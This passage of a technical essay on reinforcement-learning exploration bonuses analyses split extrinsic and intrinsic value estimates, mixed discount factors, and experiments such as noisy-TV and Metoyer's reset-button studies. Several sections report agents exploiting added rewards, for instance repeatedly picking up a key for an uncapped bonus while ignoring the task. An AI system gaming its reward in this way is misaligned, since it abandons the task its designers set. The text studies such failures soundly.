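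The appendix extends the proof to values that the agent compresses with a squashing function, which keeps very large scores manageable for a neural network. Apart from a small correction term, the function for positive values is h(z) = √(z + 1) − 1. Squashed values can't be added directly, since h(8) + h(3) = 2 + 1 = 3, but h(11) is about 2.46. To preserve the equivalence, the agent has to undo the squashing, add the two values and squash the result.

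The trained version of Agent57 skips this and adds the squashed values directly, which can change the ranking of actions. Suppose β = 1, action A is worth 8 in extrinsic reward and 0 in intrinsic reward, and action B is worth 3 in extrinsic reward and 4 in intrinsic reward. A has the higher total, 8 against 7, but its squashed values add up to 2 and B's to about 2.24, so the agent chooses B. The paper's experiments showed little difference in performance between the two ways of adding, but the proof describes an idealised agent and applies only approximately to the trained one.

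### Both estimates have to assume the same policy

Steps 2 and 3 of the proof use the same policy π for both rewards. A designer could easily violate this condition, because the usual way to learn a single action value is Q-learning, which updates the estimate as if the agent will take the best action at the next step. If two estimates are updated separately this way, each uses the action that is best for its own reward, so they may not evaluate the same policy.

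Suppose an agent can either take an extrinsic reward of 1.2 now, which ends the episode, or wait. If it waits, it can take an extrinsic reward of 1 or an intrinsic reward of 1, but not both. There is no discounting, and β = 1.

| Option | Extrinsic estimate | Intrinsic estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 1.2 now | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Wait, each estimate assuming its own best choice | 1 | 1 | 2 |
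| Wait, both assuming the extrinsic choice | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With independent Q-learning, the agent waits because it expects a total of 2, but it can collect only 1 and misses the 1.2 it could have had. The sum of two separate maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, so this method overestimates whenever maximizing each reward requires different actions later.

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) analyses agents of this kind, in which several learners each estimate the value of one reward and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest total. It shows that the agent reaches the best overall policy if each learner uses Sarsa, which updates its estimate with the next action the agent actually takes, but a suboptimal one if each uses Q-learning. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) proves that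 if every learner observes the full state and updates towards the value of the arbitrator's preferred action, the updates add up to ordinary Q-learning on the summed reward.

Laroche and colleagues also give an example in which this error keeps an agent from ever reaching a goal. The agent stands between two goals worth r₁ and r₂, and reaching either ends the episode. Each learner values standing still as if the agent will go to that learner's goal one step later, so the total for standing still is γ(r₁ + r₂). If both rewards are 1 and γ = 0.9, standing still appears to be worth 1.8 and going to a goal only 1. The same comparison recurs at every step, so the agent never moves. With equal rewards this happens for any γ above 0.5, and making the policy more random doesn't remove the problem. A single estimate of the summed reward would have sent the agent to one of the goals. Splitting the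 estimate carelessly can therefore make an agent ignore its task even though the mixed objective is fine.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world where the best policy was to walk around some cliffs to a treasure worth 15. An agent with an independent value estimate for each reward reached the square below the treasure, then kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold estimate assumed that it could still fetch a gold bar worth 10 as long as it didn't take the treasure, while its treasure estimate assumed that it would take the treasure right after hitting the wall. Two other versions, whose estimates all assumed the same next action, learned the best policy.

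The agent that got stuck used Hybrid Reward Architecture. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately made its value estimates independent because each is easier to learn without accounting for the other rewards. They acknowledge that acting on the sum generally doesn't give the best policy. They also tested a version where every head estimates the value of acting at random. Because all the heads evaluate the same policy, their sum is exactly that policy's total value, but the policy is poor. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trains a two-legged robot, also keeps a head for each reward, but it bases every head's estimate on the action the robot's actual policy would take next.

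RND's two heads automatically evaluate the same policy, because both learn the returns of the policy that generated the experience. Agent57 learns from stored experience that older policies generated, so it has to train both networks towards the same target policy.

### Reasons to separate anyway

If the two methods are equivalent in theory, the argument for separating the values depends on how neural networks learn. Never Give Up, the agent that Agent57 improves on, used one network for the mixed value. It sometimes failed to learn even in simple environments, especially when the two rewards differed in scale and sparseness or when one was noisier. *Agent57* conjectures that a common value is hard to learn when the rewards are very different in nature. With two networks, each can adapt to the scale and variance of its own reward, and each has its own optimiser state.

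If a single network has to predict task returns of about 1 and novelty returns of about 100, a 1% error in the novelty part is as large as the whole task return. Separate networks prevent that error from affecting V_E, but it can still affect the policy because the agent adds the estimates back together when it chooses actions. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) warn in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* that if one part of a split reward has a large weight, a small error in its estimate can overshadow the other parts.

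The same limitation applies to variance. Suppose task returns have a standard deviation of 0.1, and weighted intrinsic returns vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging about 100 returns estimates V_E to within about 0.01, while estimating the mixed value equally well takes about 10,000. But the actor uses the sum of the two estimates, which is still as noisy as before. Separation helps the policy only if the network learns the two parts better than it would learn their sum.

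Optimiser state gives a more specific reason to expect this. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the step by the square root of that average. Suppose a parameter receives a steady extrinsic gradient of 0.1 and a noisy intrinsic gradient that alternates between about +10 and −10. In a single network, the divisor is about 10, so the extrinsic gradient moves the parameter by only 0.01 times the learning rate per step. In a separate extrinsic network, the divisor is 0.1, so the parameter moves a hundred times as far. Plain gradient descent has no such divisor, which is why *Agent57* limits its equivalence claim to "a simple gradient descent optimizer".

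### What a shared trunk leaves exposed

In most agents with two value heads, including the original RND agent, the heads share a trunk, which has only one optimiser state. Value interference can also occur under plain gradient descent, and a small example followed over several steps shows how long it can last.

Suppose the trunk outputs one feature, h = 1, and both heads multiply it by a weight of 1. Both estimates are therefore 1. The correct extrinsic value is 0 and the correct intrinsic value is 10, so the errors are +1 and −9. If each loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the feature is

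1 × (1 − 0) + 1 × (1 − 10) = −8

With a step size of 0.1, h rises from 1 to 1.8. If the head weights stay fixed, the extrinsic estimate also rises to 1.8, and its error grows from 1 to 1.8. In a separate network, only the extrinsic error would change the feature, and that error would shrink to 0.9.

In practice the head weights learn too, and this changes the outcome. The table gives the extrinsic error over the first four steps.

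| Steps | Shared trunk, fixed heads | Separate, fixed heads | Shared trunk, trained heads | Separate, trained heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 0.81 | 1.77 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 3.36 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

With fixed heads, the shared feature moves towards 5, a compromise that is wrong for both rewards. With trained heads, the extrinsic error still rises at first, but then falls almost to zero, well below the error of the separate network. Sharing helps in this example because the intrinsic loss makes the feature larger, which lets the extrinsic head adjust its weight faster. But a novelty bonus keeps changing as the agent explores, so it can keep disturbing the trunk. How much damage this does depends on whether the extrinsic head can adjust as fast as the trunk changes.

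In the usual two-head layout, shrinking β doesn't reduce the disturbance to the trunk, because the intrinsic head learns the unweighted intrinsic return and β enters only when the algorithm adds the advantages. At β = 0.001 the bonus hardly affects the policy directly, but its value loss changes the trunk as much as at β = 1. With a single head, a smaller β does shrink the intrinsic part of the target. Rescaling the intrinsic reward before training, or putting a smaller weight on the intrinsic value loss, reduces the disturbance when there are two heads. If the intrinsic target in the example were 2 instead of 10, the errors would be +1 and −1, and the trunk wouldn't move.

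MacGlashan and colleagues describe the same weakness more generally. The combined value is unchanged, but training many heads on one network can produce gradients that conflict or differ greatly in size. Their simplest version of soft actor-critic with separate heads, which also took the lower estimate for each reward separately, did worse than the single-value version.

Recent designs still use shared trunks. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) puts a task head and a grasp head on a common trunk, and argues that this gives each head a simpler target and reduces the influence of irrelevant noise. The simpler targets follow directly from the split. Protection from noise is less certain, because noise in the grasp target can still reach the task head through the trunk. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* suggests a possible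 benefit besides reduced interference, that a separate head can fit the scale of its own reward. This is possible even when the heads share everything else.

### Conflict in the policy update

Fully separate value networks still feed a single policy. Suppose the policy has two parameters, and the gradients of the two returns with respect to them are g_E = (1, 0) for the extrinsic return and g_I = (−2, 1) for the intrinsic return. At β = 1, the policy moves in the direction

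g_E + βg_I = (−1, 1)

For a small step of size α, each return changes by approximately α times the inner product of its gradient with this direction. The extrinsic return falls by about α, the intrinsic return rises by about 3α, and the mixed return rises by about 2α. The update is correct for the mixed reward but lowers the task return.

Since g_E and g_I are the true gradients, more accurate critics would only estimate this harmful step more precisely. A smaller β would help, because the extrinsic return changes by α(1 − 2β), which is positive when β is below 0.5. The designer could also combine the gradients differently, for instance by projecting out the part of g_I that opposes g_E, which requires computing the two gradients separately.

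A step like this isn't always a mistake, because the gradients describe only how the returns change near the current policy. The agent may lose a little task reward now and find a much larger reward later. If it has never found any task reward, its estimate of g_E may be close to zero, and there is little conflict to detect.

### Different endings and different horizons

So far both estimates have used the same discount factor and stopped at the same point. Burda and colleagues introduced two heads for RND largely so that each estimate could have its own discount factor and stopping point, which isn't possible with a single head.

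"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" reports that, in early experiments with only the intrinsic reward, the agent explored better if its returns continued past "game over". The paper gives the example of a player, Alice, attempting a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If she fails, she only has to replay some familiar parts of the game, but a return that stops at "game over" treats failure as the loss of all future novelty. Suppose the secret room is worth 3 in novelty, she succeeds 25% of the time, and playing safe is worth 1. If failure is worth 0, an attempt is worth 0.75 and she plays safe. If failure leads to a new game worth 0.8, an attempt is worth 1.35 and she tries it.

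If extrinsic returns continue past "game over", an agent might collect a reward near the start, lose on purpose, and repeat this forever. For example, suppose restarting lets the agent collect a reward of 1 every ten steps, while playing on leads to a reward of 5 after 100 steps. At γ = 0.99, losing on purpose right after the first reward would be worth about 9.5, while playing on to collect the 5 before starting the restart loop would be worth about 5.3. If extrinsic returns stop at "game over", losing is worth 0 and playing on is worth about 1.8, so the agent plays on.

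With two heads, the agent can stop the extrinsic return at the end of a game and continue the intrinsic return into the next one. At the last step, the extrinsic target is just the last reward, r_E, while the intrinsic target is r_I + γ_I V_I(s₀), where s₀ is the first state of the next game. A single head predicts only the total, so the algorithm can't separate out the part to carry into the next game.

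Burda and colleagues suggest that separate targets also give the critic more information to learn from and keep the fixed task reward function separate from the changing bonus. They therefore expected two heads to help even when both returns stop at "game over", but they found no benefit in that case in their experiments.

Two heads also allow different discount factors. By default, RND uses γ_E = 0.999 for the task and γ_I = 0.99 for novelty. This seems to solve a problem from the wandering example, where a high discount factor let the agent value distant task rewards but also made it easier to distract. The agent can now give weight to distant task rewards without giving as much to distant novelty.

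### A preference that reverses on the way

The wandering example can be used to test this idea. The numbers below are an original calculation for the example, not a published result. As before, the goal is worth 1, the weighted bonus is 0.02 per step and endless wandering is worth 2. Going straight to a goal T steps away is worth 2(1 − 0.99ᵀ) in novelty plus 0.999ᵀ for the goal, so

Goal − Wandering = 0.999ᵀ − 2 × 0.99ᵀ

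| Steps to the goal | Going to the goal | Wandering |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.55 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.17 | 2.00 |
| 77 | 2.003 | 2.00 |
| 76 | 1.995 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 2.00 |

The goal plan is better from 77 or more steps away and worse from any closer. If both discount factors were 0.99, or both 0.999, wandering would be better at every distance, so mixing them makes the goal more attractive from far away. But an agent that sets out for the goal from 100 steps away prefers wandering after 24 steps. From far away, the novelty it would lose by ending the episode is so distant that it hardly counts. As the agent gets closer, its estimate of this loss grows faster than its estimate of the goal's value.

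Comparing only these two plans makes the agent look better than it is, because it can also plan to wander for a while and then go to the goal. The best plan of this kind reaches the goal in 332 steps and is worth about 2.65, so an agent 100 steps away plans to wander for 232 steps first. At the next step, the best plan is again to arrive 332 steps later, so an agent that keeps revising its plan never reaches the goal.

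Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, calls this pattern the Procrastinator's Peril. In his example, play gives a reward of 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing forever is worth 1.00. Playing today and working from tomorrow on is worth 3.20, more than any other plan, so the agent plays today. But it faces the same choice every day, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of the plans he compares.

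Pitis proves that this problem doesn't depend on the particular numbers. He assumes that an agent combining several objectives should follow the standard axioms of rational choice, be indifferent between two options if they are equally good under every objective, and still agree tomorrow with the plan it makes today. No way of combining arbitrary objectives meets all these conditions if their discount factors can differ and the combined reward depends only on the current state and action. One solution is to let the combined reward depend on the past, so that an agent that has already played gets less for playing again. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) cites earlier work on objectives that add values with different discount factors, so the problem isn't specific to novelty bonuses.

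Mixed discounts can make a previously safe bonus harmful. At γ = 0.99 for both rewards, a bonus of 0.005 is below the threshold of 0.01, and the agent goes straight to the goal. If γ_E is raised to 0.999, waiting one more step at the goal adds 0.005 in bonus and reduces the discounted task reward by only 0.001. An actor-critic agent with exact values, which learns a fixed probability of taking the goal at each step, would settle at a probability of about 0.00125 and so wait about 800 steps on average.

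Agent57 avoids the reversal by using the same discount factor for both rewards within each policy. It trains 32 policies with different combinations of β and γ, and generally gives the more exploratory ones shorter horizons. It can therefore still use a short horizon for novelty without combining two horizons in one decision.

RND combines two horizons, but its intrinsic returns continue into the next episode, which counteracts the problem. If the next episode offers as much novelty, going to the goal is worth 2 + 0.999ᵀ and wandering is worth 2, so the agent goes straight to the goal from any distance. If the next episode starts in rooms the agent already knows, finishing again means losing intrinsic reward, and the agent may put it off.

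## Experiments in which the added reward displaces the task

To explain why an agent neglects its task, researchers have to compare the mixed reward it would earn by neglecting the task with what it would earn by doing it. If neglect earns more, the added reward has changed the objective. If doing the task would earn more, the agent has failed to learn what the mixed reward favours. Viteri and colleagues didn't need this comparison because they computed the best policies exactly. With trained agents, researchers have to make it case by case, and few experiments include it.

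### The noisy television

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with a prediction-error bonus. In most of the 54 environments, the agents received no task reward. With one version of the bonus, they still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers suggest that designers lay out games so that a player who looks for new things also makes progress. In some games, however, a curious agent did worse than a random one.

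Because curiosity and score so often aligned, the researchers had to build an environment to show the noisy-TV problem. They started with a nine-room maze that gave a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room farthest from the start. PPO without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while agents with the bonus typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

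This bonus never fades, so watching television forever could be the best policy for the mixed reward. But the fact that some agents eventually reached the goal suggests that, at the weight used, the television may only have delayed learning. Burda and colleagues did not calculate which behaviour would yield more reward, so the result fits either explanation.

The same problem later appeared in Atari games with no television. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues replaced the RND bonus with the error in predicting the next observation's features and kept everything else the same, including the two value heads. The games repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether one more step would take it into the next room. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the trained agent went back and forth between two rooms. Its mean score was 400, compared with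 8,152 for the RND agent and 2,497 for PPO with no bonus. Similar behaviour appeared in *Private Eye*, where the agent scored 33 and PPO alone scored 105.

The bonus probably changed the objective. The agent was still oscillating at the end of training, the bonus couldn't fade, and the next task reward may have been hundreds of steps away. Nobody confirmed this by computing the best policy, though. Two value heads didn't prevent the problem, which is what the theory predicts for a changed objective.

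The RND agent doesn't have this weakness. But once it had collected all the task rewards it could get reliably, as judged by its extrinsic value estimate, it often started interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers think this may be because dangerous situations are hard to get into and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

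This case is much milder than that of the oscillating agent. The RND agent had already collected the rewards it had discovered, so it lost little by interacting with skulls, except perhaps the chance to find more.

The same game also has a problem that a smaller bonus would make worse. The first level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors, which give an immediate reward. The novelty bonus is too small to counteract these short-term task rewards.

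### Rewarding progress instead of error

When a bonus never fades because the agent can't learn to predict noise, one solution is to reward improvement in its predictions. Hou, An and Du (2025) call their version learning progress monitoring (LPM) in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. The agent trains one model to predict the next observation and a second to estimate what the first model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the logarithm of the old error minus the logarithm of the new one.

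If an update halves the prediction error at a doorway from 0.4 to 0.2, the bonus there is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the error on a screen of static is 0.4 both before and after the update, the bonus for watching it is zero. Hou and colleagues prove, under assumptions that include normally distributed noise, that the bonus is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information.

In a test with images of handwritten digits, the LPM bonus for both predictable and random transitions fell to zero after about 150 steps. A rival method, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, took about 400. Agents with different bonuses then explored a three-room maze with 2,176 states, in three versions: one without noise, one with a wall of random pixels, and one where standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM agents visited 1,348 states on average, 7.6% more than agents with the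 next-best bonus. But in the version without noise, a bonus based on how far apart states are in time did best.

A second test used a simulated car on a hill, with an extra action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows what percentage of the state space agents covered when using LPM and three of the six alternatives.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
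|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |

LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added, but four of the six alternatives covered more without noise. With noise, LPM led the next-best method by 6 points, but its own results varied by about 15 points over only five runs. The evidence that LPM resists noise is therefore stronger than the evidence that it explores better overall.

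These tests measured exploration, but the researchers also trained agents with task rewards in three Atari games. In the noisy versions, two extra idle actions replaced the screen with a random picture. Adding this noise lowered the LPM agent's score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The agent with the bonus that did best in *Space Invaders* without noise lost its entire score when noise was added. LPM had the highest score in four of the six comparisons.

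LPM removes one cause of a changed objective, but an agent can still make progress at predicting things unrelated to its task. In a grid world where too much curiosity leads agents into lava, LPM did only about as well as an ordinary prediction-error bonus.

### Changed behaviour in small grid worlds

Researchers often test bonuses on tasks that an agent can't learn without one, which leaves no normal behaviour for comparison. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used five maps from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and PPO could learn four of them without a bonus in most runs. They tested three bonuses:

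- State Count, the 1/√n count bonus.
- Max Entropy, which pays the agent for choosing its actions unpredictably.
- ICM, a curiosity bonus for prediction error.

They trained each with and without reward matching, which later subtracts every bonus. They ran each combination ten times per map and tuned β by hand.

Besides the task return, the experiments measured "policy divergence", the sum over all tiles of the absolute difference between the share of time a trained agent spends on a tile and the share spent there by an agent trained without a bonus. For example, if one agent divides its time 50–50 between two tiles and another divides it 30–70, the divergence is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical visiting patterns to 2 for agents that never visit the same tile. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the raw bonus and the second is with reward matching.

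| Bonus | DoorKey-8x8 | Empty-16x16 | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Max Entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

Reward matching brought behaviour closer to that of the agent without a bonus in only 5 of 12 cases. However, a large divergence isn't necessarily bad. In DoorKey-8x8, where the agent needs a key to open a door, PPO alone failed in two of ten runs, and all three bonuses led to earlier success. In the empty room, Max Entropy agents took a better route than agents without a bonus. The study also doesn't report how much two agents without a bonus differ from each other, so it is unclear how much of the divergence the bonuses caused.

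The clearest harm was in FourRooms, where the agent must search several rooms for a goal. All three raw bonuses lowered the average task return. Max Entropy and ICM agents spent much of their time in or near the room where they started. In RedBlueDoors, where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, Max Entropy agents learned to go to the red door but appeared to ignore the blue one.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that the extra wandering is reward hacking, but a changed objective is very unlikely to explain it for Max Entropy, whose weight in FourRooms was only 0.00001. At that weight, an agent choosing at random among six actions would earn a bonus of about 0.000018 per step, or a discounted total of 0.0018 if it continued forever at γ = 0.99. The typical reward for reaching the goal was around 0.6, over 300 times as much. In RedBlueDoors the weight was ten times smaller.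 The poor results must therefore come from failed learning or chance differences between runs. A tiny bonus can still influence an agent that hasn't found any task reward yet, especially if the algorithm rescales small advantages to a standard size.

State Count, by contrast, plausibly changed the objective in FourRooms for much of training, because its weight there was 1 and a 1/√n bonus fades slowly.

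Reward matching helped some agents and hurt others. In FourRooms, Max Entropy with matching was the only bonus that didn't lower the average return. In a larger DoorKey map that PPO alone never learned, State Count succeeded in six of ten runs with matching and in four without it. But in RedBlueDoors, State Count learned the task in all ten runs without matching and in only seven with it. Matching can't have changed the best policy, so in the other three runs the agent must have failed to learn it.

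All these agents had separate extrinsic and intrinsic critics on top of shared lower layers, but their behaviour still changed. The study had no single-critic agents for comparison, so it can't show whether the separation reduced the change.

### A capped reward and a reset button

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, made the comparison of returns that most other experiments lack. The added reward works somewhat like hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step until the agent does something to relieve it. The agent's total drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs:

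D = 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75

The intrinsic reward at each step is the fall in D. If picking up a key reduces one need from 0.5 to 0, the agent earns 0.25. It loses reward whenever the need grows back. Over an episode, the rewards therefore add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, which can't exceed 0.75 because D is never negative. Discounting doesn't raise this limit. An agent that never completes the task gets at most 0.75.

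Metoyer then gave the agent a button that resets all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start immediately gives the agent the full reward of 0.75. Each later press only gives back the reward the agent has lost as its needs grew since the previous press.

The main task was DoorKey-8x8, with up to 640 steps per episode and a reward that falls from 1 towards 0.1 the longer the agent takes. In the second task, KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key and pick up a ball behind a locked door. Each agent trained with PPO for two million steps, with 20 random seeds per setting. In the table, "normalised" means PPO rescaled the advantages in each small batch to a standard size.

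| Task | Growth of needs per step | Advantages | Solved without button | Solved with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Normalised | 20/20 | 1/20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Not normalised | 20/20 | 0/20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Normalised | 11/20 | 1/20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Not normalised | 20/20 | 0/20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Normalised | 20/20 | 0/20 |

In DoorKey, the button reduced the total from 71 of 80 seeds to 2 of 80.

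To check whether the button had changed the objective, Metoyer computed the returns of successful routes in 200 random layouts of each task. An agent that presses the button once and then takes the typical shortest route in DoorKey, which is 17 steps, earns about 0.8 in discounted task reward plus nearly all of the 0.75. Across all the layouts and the growth rates tested with the button, the best route with one or two presses returned at least 1.462. The trained DoorKey agents got only about 0.7. The mixed reward strongly favoured completing the task, so the agents' low returns were a failure of learning.

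An agent could have earned much more than 0.75 even without the full knowledge of the layout that these routes assume. Agents that saw only the 7×7 area in front of them solved the task when there was no button. At the slower growth rate with normalised advantages, they had almost entirely stopped using the action that later became the button, so their policies would have worked just as well with the button present.

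### Why the agents didn't learn

The trained agents spent only a minority of their steps pressing the button. They pressed it on 6–10% of steps at the slower growth rate and 19–27% at the faster rate, compared with 14.3% for a policy that chooses randomly among the seven actions. Their other actions were close to random too. They picked up the key in 73–92% of episodes but got through the door in only 14–17%.

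The agents also rarely learned the task and then lost it. All but one of the 80 DoorKey seeds reached the goal at least once, usually early in training. Of those, 77 ended up failing, and only 7 of the 77 had shown clear progress before declining.

Metoyer suggests an untested explanation. Even a nearly random agent presses the button often enough to keep its needs low. The trained agents collected 93–96% of the maximum intrinsic return this way, so they had little more to gain from that reward. They rarely reached the goal, and the rewards from frequent small changes in their needs may have drowned out the reward for reaching it. Normalising advantages could make this worse, because the frequent rewards then determine the scale for the whole batch. The experiment can't isolate the effect of normalisation, because without it PPO failed to learn DoorKey from the task reward alone.

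PPO also gives agents a small incentive to keep their actions unpredictable. Since these policies stayed nearly random, that incentive may have contributed, but all the runs used the same setting for it.

Penalising button presses solved the problem. This table is for DoorKey with growth of 1/160 and normalised advantages. The last column is the average success rate over all of training.

| Cost per press | Seeds solved | Average success during training |
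|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/20 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 3/20 | 0.147 |
| 0.1 | 20/20 | 0.601 |
| 1 | 20/20 | 0.816 |
| No button | 20/20 | 0.901 |

In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. A penalty of 0.1 is roughly nine times that, and Metoyer tested no values between 0.01 and 0.1. The preregistered prediction was that only 3 of 20 seeds would succeed at a penalty of 0.1, so the recovery was larger than expected.

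PPO with only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 seeds. Compared with this baseline, the added reward helped a lot when there was no button and hurt when there was a button that was free to press.

### Dropping the key and picking it up again

In the DoorKey setting where only 11 of 20 seeds succeeded without a button, the other nine repeatedly picked up the key, dropped it and picked it up again. This relieves the need to pick things up but lets the other two needs grow. This was also a failure of learning, since at a still faster growth rate of 1/20, agents that did this had an average discounted return of −0.94, while the best successful route returned at least 0.97 in every layout.

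Metoyer also tested an uncapped reward, which gave a fixed amount for each event, including repeats. All 20 agents learned to exploit it, picking up the key about 297 times per episode for an intrinsic return of 77. Over 640 steps, this is about 0.12 per step, or 12 times the threshold of 0.01 at which wandering becomes better than reaching a goal worth 1. Ignoring the task was optimal here because the reward had changed the objective. A better learning algorithm would therefore not stop this behaviour, though it would stop the similar behaviour seen with the capped reward.

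Turning off advantage normalisation eliminated the key-dropping with the capped reward but not with the uncapped one. It also left PPO unable to learn DoorKey without an added reward. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but nearly all of them later stopped.

### A reward chosen by search

The capped reward was designed by hand, and a reward chosen for its results might hold up better. A sequel, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), used a computer search to try 240 versions of the reward. Each had four needs, for new views, pickups, drops and opening or closing things. The search varied how much each need counted, how much an event relieved it and how fast it grew back, and scored each version by how well PPO learned DoorKey and one other task.

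The reward selected by the main search method raised average success during training from 0.004 to 0.457 on a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had never used. The original hand-designed reward reached 0.768, but for that task Metoyer had built in information about which key and door events mattered.

When Metoyer added a free reset button to DoorKey, average success with the selected reward fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of seeds solved fell from 20 of 20 to 4. PPO with only the task reward had averaged 0.286. The search for rewards had never included a button, so it could not select for rewards that still worked when one was present.

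Again, the objective probably favoured completing the task. With this reward, an agent that fails the task can earn at most 0.64. By a rough calculation, pressing the button once and then taking a 26-step route, the longest optimal route in the first study's DoorKey sample, would return about 1.4. The agents with the button collected an average of 0.637 in intrinsic reward per episode, almost the maximum, and pressed the button on only 7.9% of steps near the end of training.

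### Would separate value estimates have helped?

Both of Metoyer's studies used a single critic head to predict the mixed return, so they don't test separate value estimates. They are still relevant because the failure was in learning. Better value estimates might help with that, although they can't fix a changed objective.

A separate extrinsic critic wouldn't have to track the agent's changing needs, so it might learn the value of reaching the goal more accurately. But the actor would still learn from the sum of the two advantages. If frequent relief rewards outweigh the goal in that sum, as Metoyer suggests, separate critics wouldn't fix that. Normalising the two advantages separately would give the goal more weight, but only in batches where the agent had reached it.

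The findings may also be specific to these agents and tasks. Every agent used PPO with nearly the same settings in small grid worlds, and the sequel tested the button only in DoorKey. The first study's software missed some events, including all door openings in the first episode of each parallel environment. The sequel corrected this error and found a similar collapse, so the error probably did not cause it.

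## Experiments comparing one value estimate with two

Metoyer's agents all had a single critic, so their failures don't show whether a second one would have helped. Testing this requires training agents that differ only in the critic. With exact estimates, equal discount factors and the same stopping points, such agents would behave identically, so any difference has to come from how neural networks learn. But most experiments also change something else, and that change often explains the result.

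### One head or two in *Montezuma's Revenge*

The cleanest comparison is in the RND paper. Burda and colleagues trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with three kinds of critic:

- one head for the mixed return, which stopped at "game over"
- two heads, with both returns stopping at "game over"
- two heads, with the intrinsic return continuing into the next game

Both discount factors were 0.99, and most runs in the paper lasted about two billion frames. The researchers tested each critic with two kinds of policy, one with memory of earlier screens and one without.

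When both returns stopped at "game over", one value head did slightly better than two. The gap was larger for policies with memory, but their results also varied more between runs. Agents found more rooms when the intrinsic return continued past "game over", although their average score stayed about the same.

This is weak evidence that one head is better, because the gap was small and the paper's experiments used only three to ten seeds each. It is stronger evidence that a second head alone doesn't help much in this game. The researchers had already addressed one likely problem, that one return would be much larger than the other, by rescaling the intrinsic reward and clipping game rewards to between −1 and 1.

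The larger gain came from using different discount factors for the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, which requires two heads. With γ_I fixed at 0.99, raising γ_E from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising γ_I to 0.999 as well made it worse. Every agent in this test had two heads, so the test doesn't show whether a second head helps when the discount factors are equal.

The size of this gain is uncertain. The results for the policy without memory came from five seeds, and the researchers found a large discrepancy when they ran ten new seeds with the best setting. They think a few discrete choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or the right, produce many outliers in this game. They had also changed their code between the two sets of runs, and they recommend that later work compare against the newer one. If new seeds and minor code changes can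 change the results this much, the single head's small lead could easily be chance.

### A coin that ends the episode

*Agent57* contains the strongest evidence for separation. In its predecessor, Never Give Up (NGU), one network estimates the action values for all 32 policies, with an extra input specifying which policy to evaluate. The policies differ in β, the weight on the intrinsic reward, which is zero for the exploiting policy and largest for the most exploratory one. The modified version of NGU has two networks of the same design, one for extrinsic value and one for intrinsic value.

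The researchers compared the two versions in a grid world called "random coin". The agent and a coin start at random places in an empty 15×15 room. The agent can move in four directions for up to 200 steps. Stepping on the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The exploiting policy should take the shortest path to the coin. The most exploratory policy should avoid the coin and visit as many other squares as possible.

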